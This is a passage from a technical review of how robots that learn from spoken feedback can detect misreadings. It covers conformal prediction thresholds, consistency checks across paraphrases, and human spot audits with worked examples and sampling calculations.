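| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exactly the valid options kept | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

The explanations raise the model's confidence in the right option, so calibration sets a higher cutoff and fewer wrong options pass it. Most of the questions this avoids are ones KnowNo asked about clear instructions.

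The version without a guarantee did better still on every measure except the help rate, where lower isn't always better because a robot should ask about an ambiguous instruction. On 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, it succeeded 92 percent of the time with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 85 percent for KnowNo. But it cost about twice as much to run, a developer can't set its error rate in advance, and good results on these tasks may not carry over to a user's complaints about a coffee cup.

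For feedback, the stored examples would be past corrections, each with a record of what the speaker meant. If a record were wrong, the model would write a plausible explanation for the misreading and reuse it later, much as DROC could reuse a wrong note in its memory. Each new example can also change which explanations the model is given, and therefore its confidences, so a threshold computed before the addition may no longer be suitable. Developers would have to freeze the collection or recalibrate whenever it changes.

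### Fine-tuning for smaller sets

Developers usually finish training a language model before anyone applies a conformal threshold to it, so nothing in the training discourages wrong options from landing just above the cutoff. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty for this. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is

−log p + λ · ψ · max(0, r − δ)

Here p is the model's confidence in the right action, r is its highest confidence in any wrong action, and δ is the current conformal cutoff. The factor ψ is close to 1 when p is well above δ and close to 0 when p is well below it. The standard first term raises p. The added term lowers r, but mainly once the right action is in the prediction set. The constant λ, usually 0.1 in the experiments, sets the weight of the added term.

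In the coffee example, training would lower the model's confidence in the rival reading from 0.30 to below the cutoff of 0.28, and the robot would then stop asking. The system recomputes δ at regular intervals because the model's confidences shift during training.

The experiments used Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, in a simulated grid of keys, balls, boxes and doors, with instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". With a 95 percent target, the model needed help at every step before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 missions produced most of the improvement, cutting the help rate to 12.7 percent, and the added penalty brought it down to 9.7 percent.

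The last column of the table divides the permitted errors by the share of missions that CoFineLLM finished without a question.

| Target | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM | Most that could be wrong among those missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 16% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 14% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 10% |
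| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 10% |

Raising the target from 95 to 96 percent increased the help rate by more than a third but did not change the worst case. Errors were much rarer than the guarantee allowed. Between 97 and 99 percent of missions succeeded at every target, so at most about 3 percent of those in which the robot did not ask for help went wrong.

These instructions were clear, though. The model hesitated because it didn't know how to reach the yellow ball, and training can fix that, but it can't reveal what a particular user meant by "Not so close!" If most people in the training data meant close to the laptop, the penalty could push the other reading, close to the user, below the cutoff, and the robot would stop asking about it. Recalibrating afterwards would keep average coverage at its target, but the errors would fall mainly on people who meant themselves.

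### Errors that fall on one person

Average coverage can meet its target even when coverage for a minority is very poor. Suppose that 90 of every 100 remarks a robot hears come from a woman and 10 from her father, who phrases things differently. If the prediction set contains the right reading for 97 percent of her remarks and 27 percent of his, overall coverage is still 90 percent, so the robot can meet a 90 percent target while discarding the right reading of nearly three in four of his remarks. Coverage can also be this poor for one kind of remark, such as complaints about distance.

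Developers can avoid this by calibrating each group separately, as Ren and colleagues did for instructions that were vague about names, numbers and positions. Each group then has its own guarantee, but it also needs its own labelled cases, up to 400 if the developers want KnowNo's safety margin. The system also has to identify which group a remark belongs to before interpreting it, which is easy enough when the groups are speakers but harder when they are types of vagueness.

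Another approach lets the score depend on the situation. KnowNo always uses one minus the model's confidence as the score. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to compute the score from several features. For image labeling, these include the label's probability, its rank and its distance from the top label. They then calibrate the learned scores on separate data, which preserves the average guarantee. On three image collections, the learned scores made prediction sets 4.7 to 9.9 percent smaller than fixed scores did.

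Their navigation experiment compared a fixed safety margin with one that adapts to context. The standard conformal method gave a simulated robot the same margin everywhere. The learned version set a margin for each point on the path from 20 features, such as the width of the passage and the density of obstacles. Its training penalised a margin that was too small four times as heavily as one that was too large, and calibration then added the same constant to every margin. In tests with missed glass walls, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's position, the robot succeeded in 91.5 percent of runs with the learned margins and 87.8 percent with the fixed margin. The learned margins lengthened the path by 4.5 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for the fixed margin, because the robot kept its distance near doorways and corners but passed closer to obstacles in open space.

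A feedback system could use features such as whether the remark names an object and how many objects stand near the arm. It might then ask more often about "Not so close!" and less often about "Keep the cup away from my laptop". Kumar and colleagues tested no language model and measured no help rate, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The guarantee is also still an average, so if none of the features captures how the father speaks, the learned score won't protect him.

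### When the remarks change

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Learning from corrections undermines this assumption, because each correction changes the reward, which changes the robot's path and therefore what the user says next. After the arm has moved away from the laptop, she may say "a bit more" or "now it's too slow", and calibration remarks collected with an untrained robot may include nothing similar. After a misreading, she'll complain about behaviour that never came up during calibration.

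KnowNo's method for multi-step tasks covers only part of this, because it still requires separate trials to be independent. A household's corrections form one long sequence with no natural point to start a new trial.

The language model can also change. If the provider replaces it, the confidences shift and the old threshold is no longer valid. This is easier to fix than a change in the user's habits, because developers don't need new remarks. What people meant by their old remarks hasn't changed, so developers can run the stored remarks through the new model, mark which of its options matches each recorded meaning, and compute a new threshold.

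Robust conformal prediction builds in a margin for such changes. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use it to plan safe paths among moving vehicles and pedestrians. In simplified form, the score limit becomes

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

where C is the ordinary limit, such as 0.72 in the coffee example, r is the largest change that the developers want to guard against, and Δ is the extra allowance this requires. The guarantee then holds for any new source of cases within distance r of the old one.

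One version of the method measures distance by the share of cases that may be entirely different and the amount by which the remaining scores may move. Suppose the coffee robot's developers expect that up to 5 percent of future remarks could be a completely new kind, and that the other scores could rise by up to 0.05. To keep 90 percent coverage, they have to aim for 95 percent on the old remarks, so they take the largest of their 19 scores and add 0.05. If the largest score is 0.86, the limit becomes 0.91, and the robot keeps every reading with a confidence of at least 0.09. Its question about "Not so close!" now includes "Move the cup more slowly", which had a confidence of 0.10.

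Robustness therefore means longer and more frequent questions, and the developers have to choose r before they know how much will change. If they underestimate the change, the guarantee fails without warning. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the margin by observing something that drives the change, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on data from different densities, use it to produce artificial cases for the current density, and calibrate on those. The robust margin then has to cover only the difference between artificial and real cases. In a simulator, their method kept the promised coverage under several kinds of change, while an earlier conformal planner had more safety violations. A robot that learns from feedback could similarly track how many corrections a user has made so far, but somebody would have to generate realistic remarks and specify what the imaginary speaker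 meant by each, and any errors in these would carry over into the calibration.

Coverage sometimes holds after a change even without such a margin. CoFineLLM tested its trained model on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, keeping the threshold from the original grid. Over 80 missions, the success rate was 98.1 percent against a target of 95 percent, and the help rate was 6 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. But the four types of task stayed the same, so this was a milder change than a user starting to speak differently.

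### Wrong answers and missing objects

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in a share h of cases and the person gives a wrong answer to a share w of the questions, the success rate is guaranteed only to be at least

1 − ε − h·w

With the kitchen figures and one wrong answer in ten, this comes to 1 − 0.15 − 0.067, or about 78 percent instead of 85. Wrong answers also reduce the benefit of a stricter target. If the developers lower ε by 5 percentage points and the help rate rises by 20 points, the guaranteed success rate gains 3 points when one answer in ten is wrong and nothing when one in four is wrong.

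Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. Removing options that don't fit the instruction might reduce it, since a tired user couldn't then pick them by mistake. In the tests with GPT-4 Turbo, 51 percent of KnowNo's prediction sets contained at least one such option. Introspective planning with a conformal threshold cut this to 27.5 percent. The tests didn't measure how often people choose wrongly, because no people answered the questions.

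An error in the scene description can leave the correct reading off the list. KnowNo's language model works from text, so if the vision system overlooks the laptop, the model is unlikely to list "farther from the laptop" as a reading. The option for an unlisted answer may catch the problem, but only if the model's confidence in it is above the cutoff. Developers can make this more likely by passing the calibration scenes through the camera and object detector the robot will use, because missed laptops will then raise the calibration scores and lower the cutoff. Scene descriptions typed by hand don't contain these errors, so a cutoff based on them will be too high.

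*Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a more detailed description of the scene, which it can look things up in. The system, SG-CoT, uses a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to turn a camera image into a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes, such as colour, and the relations between them, such as "inside" or "left of". The language model starts with only the instruction, the object names and the kinds of attributes and relations available. It requests the details it needs and reasons about the results, repeating this until it can either act or ask a question.

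In one example, the user wants "the block inside the red bowl" moved. The model looks up red bowls and finds two, then looks up their contents and finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other. Because the instruction matches both blocks, the model generates the question "Did you mean the yellow block or the blue block?"

Rana and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials. The instruction in each trial was clear, omitted the target, mentioned something absent or fitted two objects. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, SG-CoT completed 78 percent of the trials, compared with 68 percent for Inner Monologue, an earlier method that plans with feedback in words. With the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 66 and 55 percent. When Gemini received the whole graph at once instead of looking up information step by step, its success rate fell to 39 percent.

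The coffee cup example is most like the trials in which two objects fitted the instruction. On those trials, SG-CoT with Gemini did worse than Inner Monologue (51 against 62 percent). Rana and colleagues suggest that the model can simply pick one of the two objects, whereas a missing object stops it from acting. SG-CoT may also ask for clarification too often. The results don't list clear instructions separately, but if the overall detection score of 80 percent is a plain average of the four groups, Gemini recognised only about half of the clear instructions as clear.

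The method has no calibrated threshold, so a developer can't choose how often it may be wrong. It needed about four model calls per trial, twice as many as Inner Monologue, and its prompts were far longer. A script answered its questions. Errors in its graph can also mislead it, because the vision-language model infers all the relations in one step and may invent some. When a user gives feedback, the graph could show that both she and the laptop are near the cup, which is enough to ask which one she meant. It wouldn't show how far away she wants the cup to stay, or whether she wants it kept away from her phone too.

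### Models that hide their probabilities

When a provider hides the probabilities that KnowNo needs, developers can count the model's answers over repeated runs, as Sundarsingh and colleagues did. But when Ren and colleagues counted PaLM-2L's answers to 20 different prompts per case, the model sometimes never chose the right option, so its estimated confidence in that option was zero. If this happens in more calibration cases than the error level allows, the conformal cutoff drops to zero, and the robot keeps every option and asks for help every time. Counting also took 20 times as many model calls per decision.

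A robot can also ask the model for ratings. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, combine ratings with conformal prediction. Five prompts ask a language model to rate an instruction from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). One has it reason step by step, and the others concentrate on wording, context, the order of actions and safety risks. The system computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the five ratings and compares them with past instructions that people labelled as ambiguous or clear. For each of these two classes, the new instruction gets a strangeness score:

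|μ − average rating of the class| + 0.5 · σ²

Suppose "Not so close!" is rated 7, 6, 8, 7 and 7, with a mean of 7 and a variance of 0.5. If ambiguous instructions average 7.5 and clear ones 2, its score is 0.75 for the ambiguous class and 5.25 for the clear class, where a higher score means a worse fit. The system then counts how many past instructions in each class had scores at least as high. With 20 examples in a class and a 10 percent error level, it rules the class out if at most one did. It treats an instruction as clear only if it has ruled out the ambiguous class but not the clear class. Otherwise the robot can ask the surgeon to clarify, and another call to the model generates a description of what is missing, such as "Specify the location of the tissue to be cut".

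Because the system compares an ambiguous instruction only with other ambiguous ones, the error level roughly limits how many ambiguous instructions pass as clear. This is closer to what a user needs than an average over all instructions. On 40 surgical instructions, half of them ambiguous, Gemma 3 12B let 3 of the 20 ambiguous ones pass and flagged 4 of the 20 clear ones. Llama 3.2 11B let 4 ambiguous ones pass and flagged 8 clear ones. Both caught only 3 of the 5 instructions with a safety-critical ambiguity. The calibration set also has 40 instructions, and if they are the same 40, these results are probably too favourable.

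Davila and colleagues designed a detector of unclear wording, so it wouldn't notice a misreading of a clear sentence.

### Estimating doubt from several sources

A robot can be unsure because an instruction is ambiguous, because the task is unfamiliar or because the plan may fail when the robot carries it out. KnowNo combines whatever the language model knows about these into one confidence per option. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate them separately in a system called CURE and then add them up:

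U = 1 − (1 − 0.6·A)·p + 30·N

A is the estimated ambiguity (from 0 to 1), p is the plan's expected success rate, and N measures how unfamiliar the task is. Small neural networks, trained on tasks with known outcomes, estimate A and p from the internal activity of a Llama model. The system computes N with two more networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output on familiar tasks. N is the size of the second network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar tasks.

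With invented values of 0.9 for p and 0.001 for N, the total, U, is about 0.18 for an instruction with an ambiguity of 0.1 and about 0.62 for one with an ambiguity of 0.9. The robot asks when U is above a cutoff that the developers choose.

Yin and colleagues scored each method by an area that summarises how its success rate varied with its help rate, where higher is better. In kitchen tasks planned by Llama 3.3 70B, the best version of CURE scored 0.547 and KnowNo 0.395. In tabletop tasks planned by a smaller Llama model, CURE scored 0.732 and KnowNo 0.351. The researchers used only KnowNo's confidence in the top option and left out its prediction sets, so the comparison doesn't test KnowNo as published. The measure can also penalise a method with a high initial success rate, which Yin and colleagues say may be why introspective planning scored 0.005 in the kitchen tasks.

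Also asking the language model whether the instruction was ambiguous raised KnowNo's kitchen score from 0.395 to 0.501. A feedback system could add a similar question without training any extra networks.

CURE needs training for each set of tasks, and U isn't calibrated, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30 percent chance of failure. Developers could calibrate U by using it in place of the suspicion score in SCP-NL2TL, the system that limits how often a wrong formula gets accepted. This would limit the share of all remarks that are silently misread, as long as new remarks resembled the old ones.

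## Comparing readings across paraphrases and repeated runs

Some misreadings depend, for example, on the user's exact wording or on randomness in the language model's output. A consistency check can expose them by having the model read the same feedback several times. The check doesn't need the model's probabilities, and the user doesn't have to do anything if the readings agree.

For the coffee robot, the system would have a language model reword "Not so close!", perhaps as "Too near!" or "Keep more distance there". It would send each version to the reading model separately, with the same scene description and record of the user's push. A program would then put the readings in a common form and measure how much they differ. If the difference passed a threshold, the system would ask the user what she meant before learning from the feedback.

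### Putting readings in a common form

QuickLAP's readings already cover the same list of features, so a program can reduce each one to the features it changes and the direction of each change, such as "laptop clearance up".

Readings written as code, like those in Text2Reward, are harder to compare. One program might compute the distance to the laptop in a loop and another in a single line, but both give every path the same score. Two others might differ only by a minus sign but give opposite paths the highest score. Comparing the text would wrongly flag the first pair and might miss the difference between the second. It is better to run every program on the same set of paths and compare the results. This also works for weighted rewards like the one Abi Nader and colleagues use, since any set of weights ranks the paths.

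### Two measures of disagreement

One measure sorts the readings into groups that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they spread over the groups. If K readings fall into groups and a share pₖ of them is in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy over the groups is zero when all K readings are in one group and log K when each is in its own group. Dividing by log K gives a number between 0 and 1, as *HalluScan* (2026) does for chatbot answers.

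The other measure compares how the readings rank a set of paths. For two readings i and j, let d(i, j) be the share of path pairs that they put in opposite orders, with half a point when only one of them has a tie. The disagreement is the average over all pairs of readings:

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

Suppose that ten versions of "Not so close!" produce three different readings (these numbers are invented). The paths and their features are the same as in the original example.

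| Reading | Times returned | New weights (laptop, user) | Paths, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More clearance from the laptop | 6 | 1.99, 1.00 | User's side, middle, laptop's side |
| More clearance from the user | 3 | 1.00, 1.99 | Laptop's side, middle, user's side |
| A little more clearance from both | 1 | 1.50, 1.50 | Middle, then both sides tied |

The entropy is 0.90, or 0.39 after division by log 10. For the ranking measure, the laptop and user readings disagree about all three pairs of paths, so each of their 18 pairings scores 1. The reading that covers both scores 0.5 in each of its nine pairings. The total is 22.5 over 45 pairings, so D is 0.50. With ten readings, D can't go above 0.56, so this is close to the worst case.

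If the developers hold feedback when the normalised entropy is above 0.2, feedback with one dissenting reading in ten passes (0.14), but feedback with two is held (0.22). Here the system would hold the remark and ask, "Farther from the laptop, or farther from you?" The entropy would be the same if six readings had named the user and three the laptop, so it can't show which group is right. With a majority vote, the robot would have learned the correct reading here, but the misreading if those counts had been swapped.

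Developers can use the conformal methods described earlier to set the threshold from labelled past remarks, as SCP-NL2TL does for a score based partly on repeated translations.

The two measures can give different results. For example, all ten readings might raise the laptop weight with high confidence, but by amounts between 0.6 and 1.0. If the program groups them by exact value, it may find ten groups and the highest possible entropy, even though every reading puts the paths in the same order. The ranking measure correctly gives zero, but it depends on the paths the developers choose. On the FLEX desk, "avoid the laptop" and "avoid electronics" would rank the paths the same way, so the set should include paths from other scenes.

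### Where the grouping comes from

Grouping answers by meaning comes from semantic entropy, a method for detecting when a chatbot makes up facts. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it as sampling several answers to one question, grouping them and computing the entropy across the groups. A language model trained to recognise entailment puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too.

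The entailment test has to run in both directions. "Keep coffee away from electronics" entails "keep coffee away from the laptop", but the second doesn't entail the first. The two readings therefore go into separate groups, which is necessary for detecting errors of scope.

Semantic entropy is still a standard method, and two benchmarks from 2026 include it. HalluScan counts the answers in each group, while *OpenHalDet* weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which is impossible when the provider hides those probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy alone is unreliable because small changes to a model can alter these probabilities a lot. Counting answers probably doesn't avoid the problem, since the counts are estimates of the same probabilities.

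All this work concerns factual answers. A chatbot that hasn't learned a date may well give several different dates, and the spread reveals the gap. The remark "Not so close!" is ambiguous, but a model may be strongly biased toward one reading of such remarks, in which case its readings will agree.

### What agreement shows

How much agreement is worth depends on what the system varied between readings.

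| What varies | What agreement shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's random choices | The model strongly favours one reading of this exact prompt | It may favour the wrong one |
| The wording of the remark | The reading doesn't hinge on the user's exact words | The model may misread every wording, or the rewording may have changed the meaning |
| The worked examples in the prompt | The reading doesn't hinge on the examples the developers picked | The instructions that every prompt shares may be faulty |
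| The language model | The reading isn't a quirk of one model | Different models may share a habit |

Repeating the same prompt is the weakest test. With randomness set to zero, the runs agree almost automatically, so their agreement is not evidence that the model read the feedback correctly.

In one baseline for KnowNo, Ren and colleagues gave PaLM-2L 20 prompts with different worked examples and counted its answers. With a lenient target, the robot finished many tasks and asked few questions. With stricter targets, it asked more, but its success rate could eventually stop rising because its questions left out any option that none of the prompts had produced. The researchers suggest exploring ways to reduce the twentyfold increase in computation and to combine the counts with conformal prediction.

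### Asking for several interpretations at once

Twenty separate runs can all miss the same reading because no run has access to the others' output. A system could instead prompt the model to list the possible readings in one response, so that the earlier readings are in its context when it writes each new one.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) compared the two approaches on questions about a text and on database requests. One database request was "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The table gives the share of ambiguous requests for which Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, found every valid answer.

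| Method | Questions about a text | Database requests |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10.6% | 0% |
| Five independent answers | 17.9% | 0% |
| Ten independent answers | 18.7% | 0% |
| List of up to five, without reasoning first | 14.6% | 0.8% |
| List of up to five, after reasoning about the ambiguity | 35.8% | 2.3% |
| The same, after special training | 61.8% | 71.8% |

Doubling the number of independent answers from five to ten made almost no difference. Saparina and Lapata conclude that the model keeps producing the same interpretation, so the spread of its answers doesn't reflect how ambiguous the request is. If that also holds for robot feedback, ten identical readings of "Not so close!" are poor evidence that the remark is clear.

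The database figures warrant some caution because some of the zeros come from faulty database code, not from a missed interpretation. When the model gave one answer to an ambiguous request, only about half of its answers matched any valid query. Saparina and Lapata also used standard sampling settings and didn't reword the requests, and paraphrases might have brought out more of the alternatives.

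Asking for a list helped with questions about a text, but only when the model reasoned about the ambiguity first. On database requests, the list barely helped until the model was trained. Larger models did better without this training but still missed many valid answers. When the prompt also asked for each interpretation in words, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, found every valid answer for 16.0 percent of the ambiguous database requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5 percent.

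The training rewarded the model for giving all the valid answers to ambiguous requests and no extra answers to clear ones. It needed examples with several valid answers, which developers can collect wherever annotators disagree. For the coffee robot, they could show the scene to several people, ask each what "Not so close!" meant, and keep the distinct replies. Saparina and Lapata also rebalanced their examples to include three ambiguous requests for every clear one. Without this rebalancing, full coverage on the database requests fell from 74.1 to 9.2 percent in a version that also wrote out its interpretations.

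Lists have the opposite fault from repeated runs in that they include readings nobody would have meant. On clear questions about a text, 67.6 percent of the untrained model's answers were correct when it gave only one, compared with 40.2 percent when it could list several. Training did not fix this for questions about a text. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are preferable to silently committing to a wrong one when safety is at stake. That is reasonable for a robot carrying hot coffee, but each extra reading can lead to a needless question. The ranking measure could prevent some of these questions, since the robot needn't ask about two readings that rank the paths the same way.

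### Learning less from a doubtful judgement

A system can also let disagreement weaken the update instead of holding the feedback. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, using language models instead of human feedback to judge an agent's progress. They showed the model two consecutive moments of a task, such as crossing a grid to reach a goal, and asked whether the later one was an improvement. A network learned from these rankings to score single moments, and the agent's reward for each step was the rise in score.

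Suppose the model ranks moment a above moment b in a share c of repeated queries. The network's training loss for that pair is

−c · log s − (1 − c) · log(1 − s), where s = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

The loss is smallest when s equals c, which puts the scores log(c / (1 − c)) apart. A 7 to 3 split gives a gap of 0.85. A 5 to 5 split gives no gap, so the step earns no reward. In practice these gaps are approximate because one network has to score every moment.

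In a simulated test, Lin and colleagues added random errors until the rankings were only 60 percent accurate. With ten queries per pair, the agent still performed almost as well as possible. But the errors were independent from one query to the next. Ten independent judgements at 60 percent accuracy favour the right ranking 63 percent of the time, favour the wrong one 17 percent of the time, and tie 20 percent of the time. A real language model may make the same error in all ten queries, and under this formula a unanimous error creates the largest possible gap.

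Lin and colleagues also tried real repeated judgements from Mixtral, an open model whose rankings in the grid tasks were 60 to 76 percent accurate. Five queries per pair led to faster learning and higher rewards than one, so at least some of its errors varied between queries. Another result looks more like a shared misreading. A simulated one-legged hopper was supposed to move forward without falling, so they asked models to compare its speed at two moments. The weaker models favoured ever higher speeds, and Lin and colleagues suspect that this spoiled the training.

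A feedback system could use this idea by averaging the weight changes from the ten readings. In the coffee example, this raises the laptop weight by about 0.64 and the user weight by 0.35, and the arm moves to the user's side, as she wanted. If the readings had split evenly between laptop and user, both weights would rise by about 0.5 and the arm would stay in the middle. No single misreading would determine the result, but the system would neither fix what she complained about nor ask her about it.

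### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Rewording a remark can change what it means. "Back off!" sounds like a complaint about personal space, so a reading of it may mention the user even if a reading of the original would not. A paraphrase such as "Keep the cup away from my laptop" can also supply the answer that the check is supposed to test. If the paraphrasing model adds "my laptop" to every version, all ten readings will agree because they repeat that model's guess.

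*In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) filters out bad paraphrases by checking them against the measurements they describe. The paper trains a robot policy on short texts that describe where the gripper and the objects are, with 24 wordings of each description so that the policy doesn't rely on one phrasing. A language model supplied some of the synonyms. Before a sentence enters the training data, a rule-based program turns it back into numbers and compares them with the original measurements. The program discards the sentence if a position is off by more than 5 pixels or a depth by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

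The filter removed roughly 3 to 4 percent of the candidates that used the language model's synonyms. Typically the synonym had reversed a relation, such as using "in front of" when the object was behind. Entries that people had checked by hand almost never failed.

Training on varied descriptions made the policy more robust to rewording. When Yang and colleagues reworded the instructions for simulated tasks, the success rate of a policy trained on a single template fell from 95.8 to 77.2 percent, while that of the policy trained on varied descriptions fell from 97.4 to 94.6 percent. They tested a trained policy, not a language model's reading of feedback, but the result shows how much can depend on phrasing.

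Their filter works because the system has the original measurements, whereas a system given "Not so close!" has no record of what the speaker meant. A program could still require each paraphrase to name the same objects as the remark and keep its direction. This check would reject the version with "my laptop" but accept "Back off!"

If only 3.5 percent of paraphrases changed the meaning, about 30 percent of sets of ten would contain at least one bad paraphrase, and about 5 percent would contain two or more. A rule that holds feedback whenever one reading differs from the others would therefore raise many false alarms. Requiring two differing readings would raise far fewer.

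### Errors that every reading shares

A consistency check can't catch a misreading that the model repeats across every paraphrase and run. If the coffee robot's reward has no feature for the laptop, the model may read every version of "Not so close!" as being about clearance from the user, since that is the only clearance feature on the list. The entropy is then zero even though the reading is wrong. The same can happen if the camera misses the laptop and every prompt includes the same faulty scene description.

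Faults in the prompt also carry over from one reading to the next. If QuickLAP's unclear instructions cause a model to drop a minus sign, it may drop it in all ten readings. Biases in the model also persist. PaLM-2L's bias toward top drawers in the KnowNo experiments would probably have persisted however "Put the soda in the drawer" was reworded.

Switching to another language model might expose a bias like this, but it wouldn't supply a missing feature or correct the scene description. Models may also share biases from similar training text, so several could give the same wrong reading for this user.

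### The cost in computing and questions

QuickLAP makes two model calls per reading, so ten readings would take 21 calls, including one to write the paraphrases. At 0.4 to 1.5 seconds per call, making them one after another would take about 8 to 32 seconds. Running the ten readings in parallel would still require 21 calls, but would cut the delay to about three calls, or 1.2 to 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 3 seconds for a single reading.

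Grouping takes little compute when a program can compare masks or rankings, but it takes more when the readings are sentences, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of readings. Checking every pair of ten sentences in both directions takes 90 comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the compute needed for semantic entropy by using a Bayesian estimate of how the answers spread over the possible meanings.

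This check leads the system to ask the user some needless questions. Suppose the robot would read 90 of 100 remarks correctly, and each paraphrase of those 90 has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a different reading. If the system holds feedback whenever two or more of the ten readings differ from the majority, it will hold about 8 of the 90 unnecessarily. If one differing reading is enough, it will hold about 36.

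Suppose that 6 of the 10 misreadings appear in every version and the other 4 vary enough for the system to hold them. With the rule of two dissenters, the user gets about 12 questions, 8 of them needless, and the robot still learns 6 misreadings. A readback for every remark would interrupt her 100 times, and the robot would still learn 5 misreadings if she noticed half of them. On these numbers, the consistency check lets through one more misreading but interrupts her about an eighth as often. But the split between 6 and 4 is invented, and none of these experiments measured how many misreadings of robot feedback persist when the remark is reworded. If 9 of the 10 did, the user would answer about nine questions to prevent one misreading.

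## Spot audits by human reviewers

In a spot audit, people compare a sample of the model's readings with the original feedback. A misreading that the model repeats however the feedback is paraphrased can still be obvious to a person. The reviewer is usually not the user who gave the feedback, so the user is spared the work, and whoever runs the robot pays for the review.

### What the auditor sees and judges

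For each remark, the auditor needs the transcript and preferably the recording, in case the speech software got a word wrong. She also needs the scene at that moment, the user's push, the robot's list of features, the model's reading, and the reward or rule that followed from it. She uses the scene to work out what "close" might refer to, and the feature list to tell whether the model chose the wrong feature or the right one wasn't on the list.

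The reviewer then judges whether the model's reading of the feedback has the right object, direction, size and scope, and separately whether the reward or rule correctly implements that reading. Recording the kind of error helps developers find the cause. The reviewer also needs a "can't tell" option, because otherwise guesses about ambiguous feedback such as "Not so close!" would count as facts.

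It's better if a reviewer writes down her own reading of the feedback before she sees the model's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw a language model's suggested labels adopted many of them. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Grading the models against these assisted labels raised some scores by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

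In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 60 cases, and three people each checked all 60 and changed nothing. The paper describes this as human confirmation, not independent agreement, because the reviewers had started from the model's labels.

### Holding a batch or measuring it afterwards

An audit can take place before or after the robot learns. In the first case, the system stores a batch of readings, an auditor checks some of them, and the robot learns only if the batch passes. In the second, the robot learns at once, and the auditor estimates afterward how many of the readings were wrong.

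*LA4VLA* (2026) used a vision-language model to cut 9,560 robot demonstrations into 56,899 short segments, each with its own instruction. Humans then checked every segment, which is expensive, and only the 33,116 that met a quality threshold went into the training set. *MisleadQA* (2026), a set of test questions for language models, used a spot audit instead. Six annotators reviewed a sample of 150 questions after the developers had frozen the release. They confirmed that one question was faulty, but it stayed in the release.

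In *HumanoidVLN* (2026), one annotator checked every instruction for a simulated walking robot against a video of the route. A second annotator independently reviewed a random 20 percent of the instructions, and a third settled any disagreements.

Correcting only the errors in the sample leaves most of the batch's errors in place. Suppose 20 of 1,000 stored readings are wrong and an auditor checks 149 at random. She'll find about three errors, and if she fixes those and releases the rest, the robot will learn from the other 17 or so. To protect the robot, the developers also have to deal with the 851 readings nobody checked. They can review them all, or discard the batch and lose hundreds of correct readings. If the errors have a common cause, such as a prompt that makes the model drop minus signs, they can fix the prompt, rerun the whole batch and audit a new sample.

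A misreading takes more work to fix if reviewers find it after the robot has learned from it. The developers have to restore the old weights and replay the good corrections, which they can do only if the system has kept the original remarks. With a memory like DROC's, they would also have to find every note that came from a misreading.

### How many readings to check

If a share p of readings is wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one error with probability

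1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, an auditor must check at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p) readings, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 2 percent, this gives 148.3, so the auditor has to check 149 readings.

| Readings that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that a sample of 149 shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost zero |
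| 5% | 59 | 0.05% |
| 2% | 149 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 47% |

If an auditor checks a sample of 149 readings and finds no errors, we can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 2 percent of all readings are wrong. For an error-free sample of n readings, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every error and that each reading is equally likely to be sampled.

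Auditors call this discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* explains that they expect the items to comply, and that a single defect often triggers some action. The method suits a system that is almost always right. If the model misreads one remark in ten, nearly every batch will fail, and the developers would do better to estimate the error rate. With 10 errors in a random sample of 200, the estimate is 5 percent, plus or minus about 3 percentage points.

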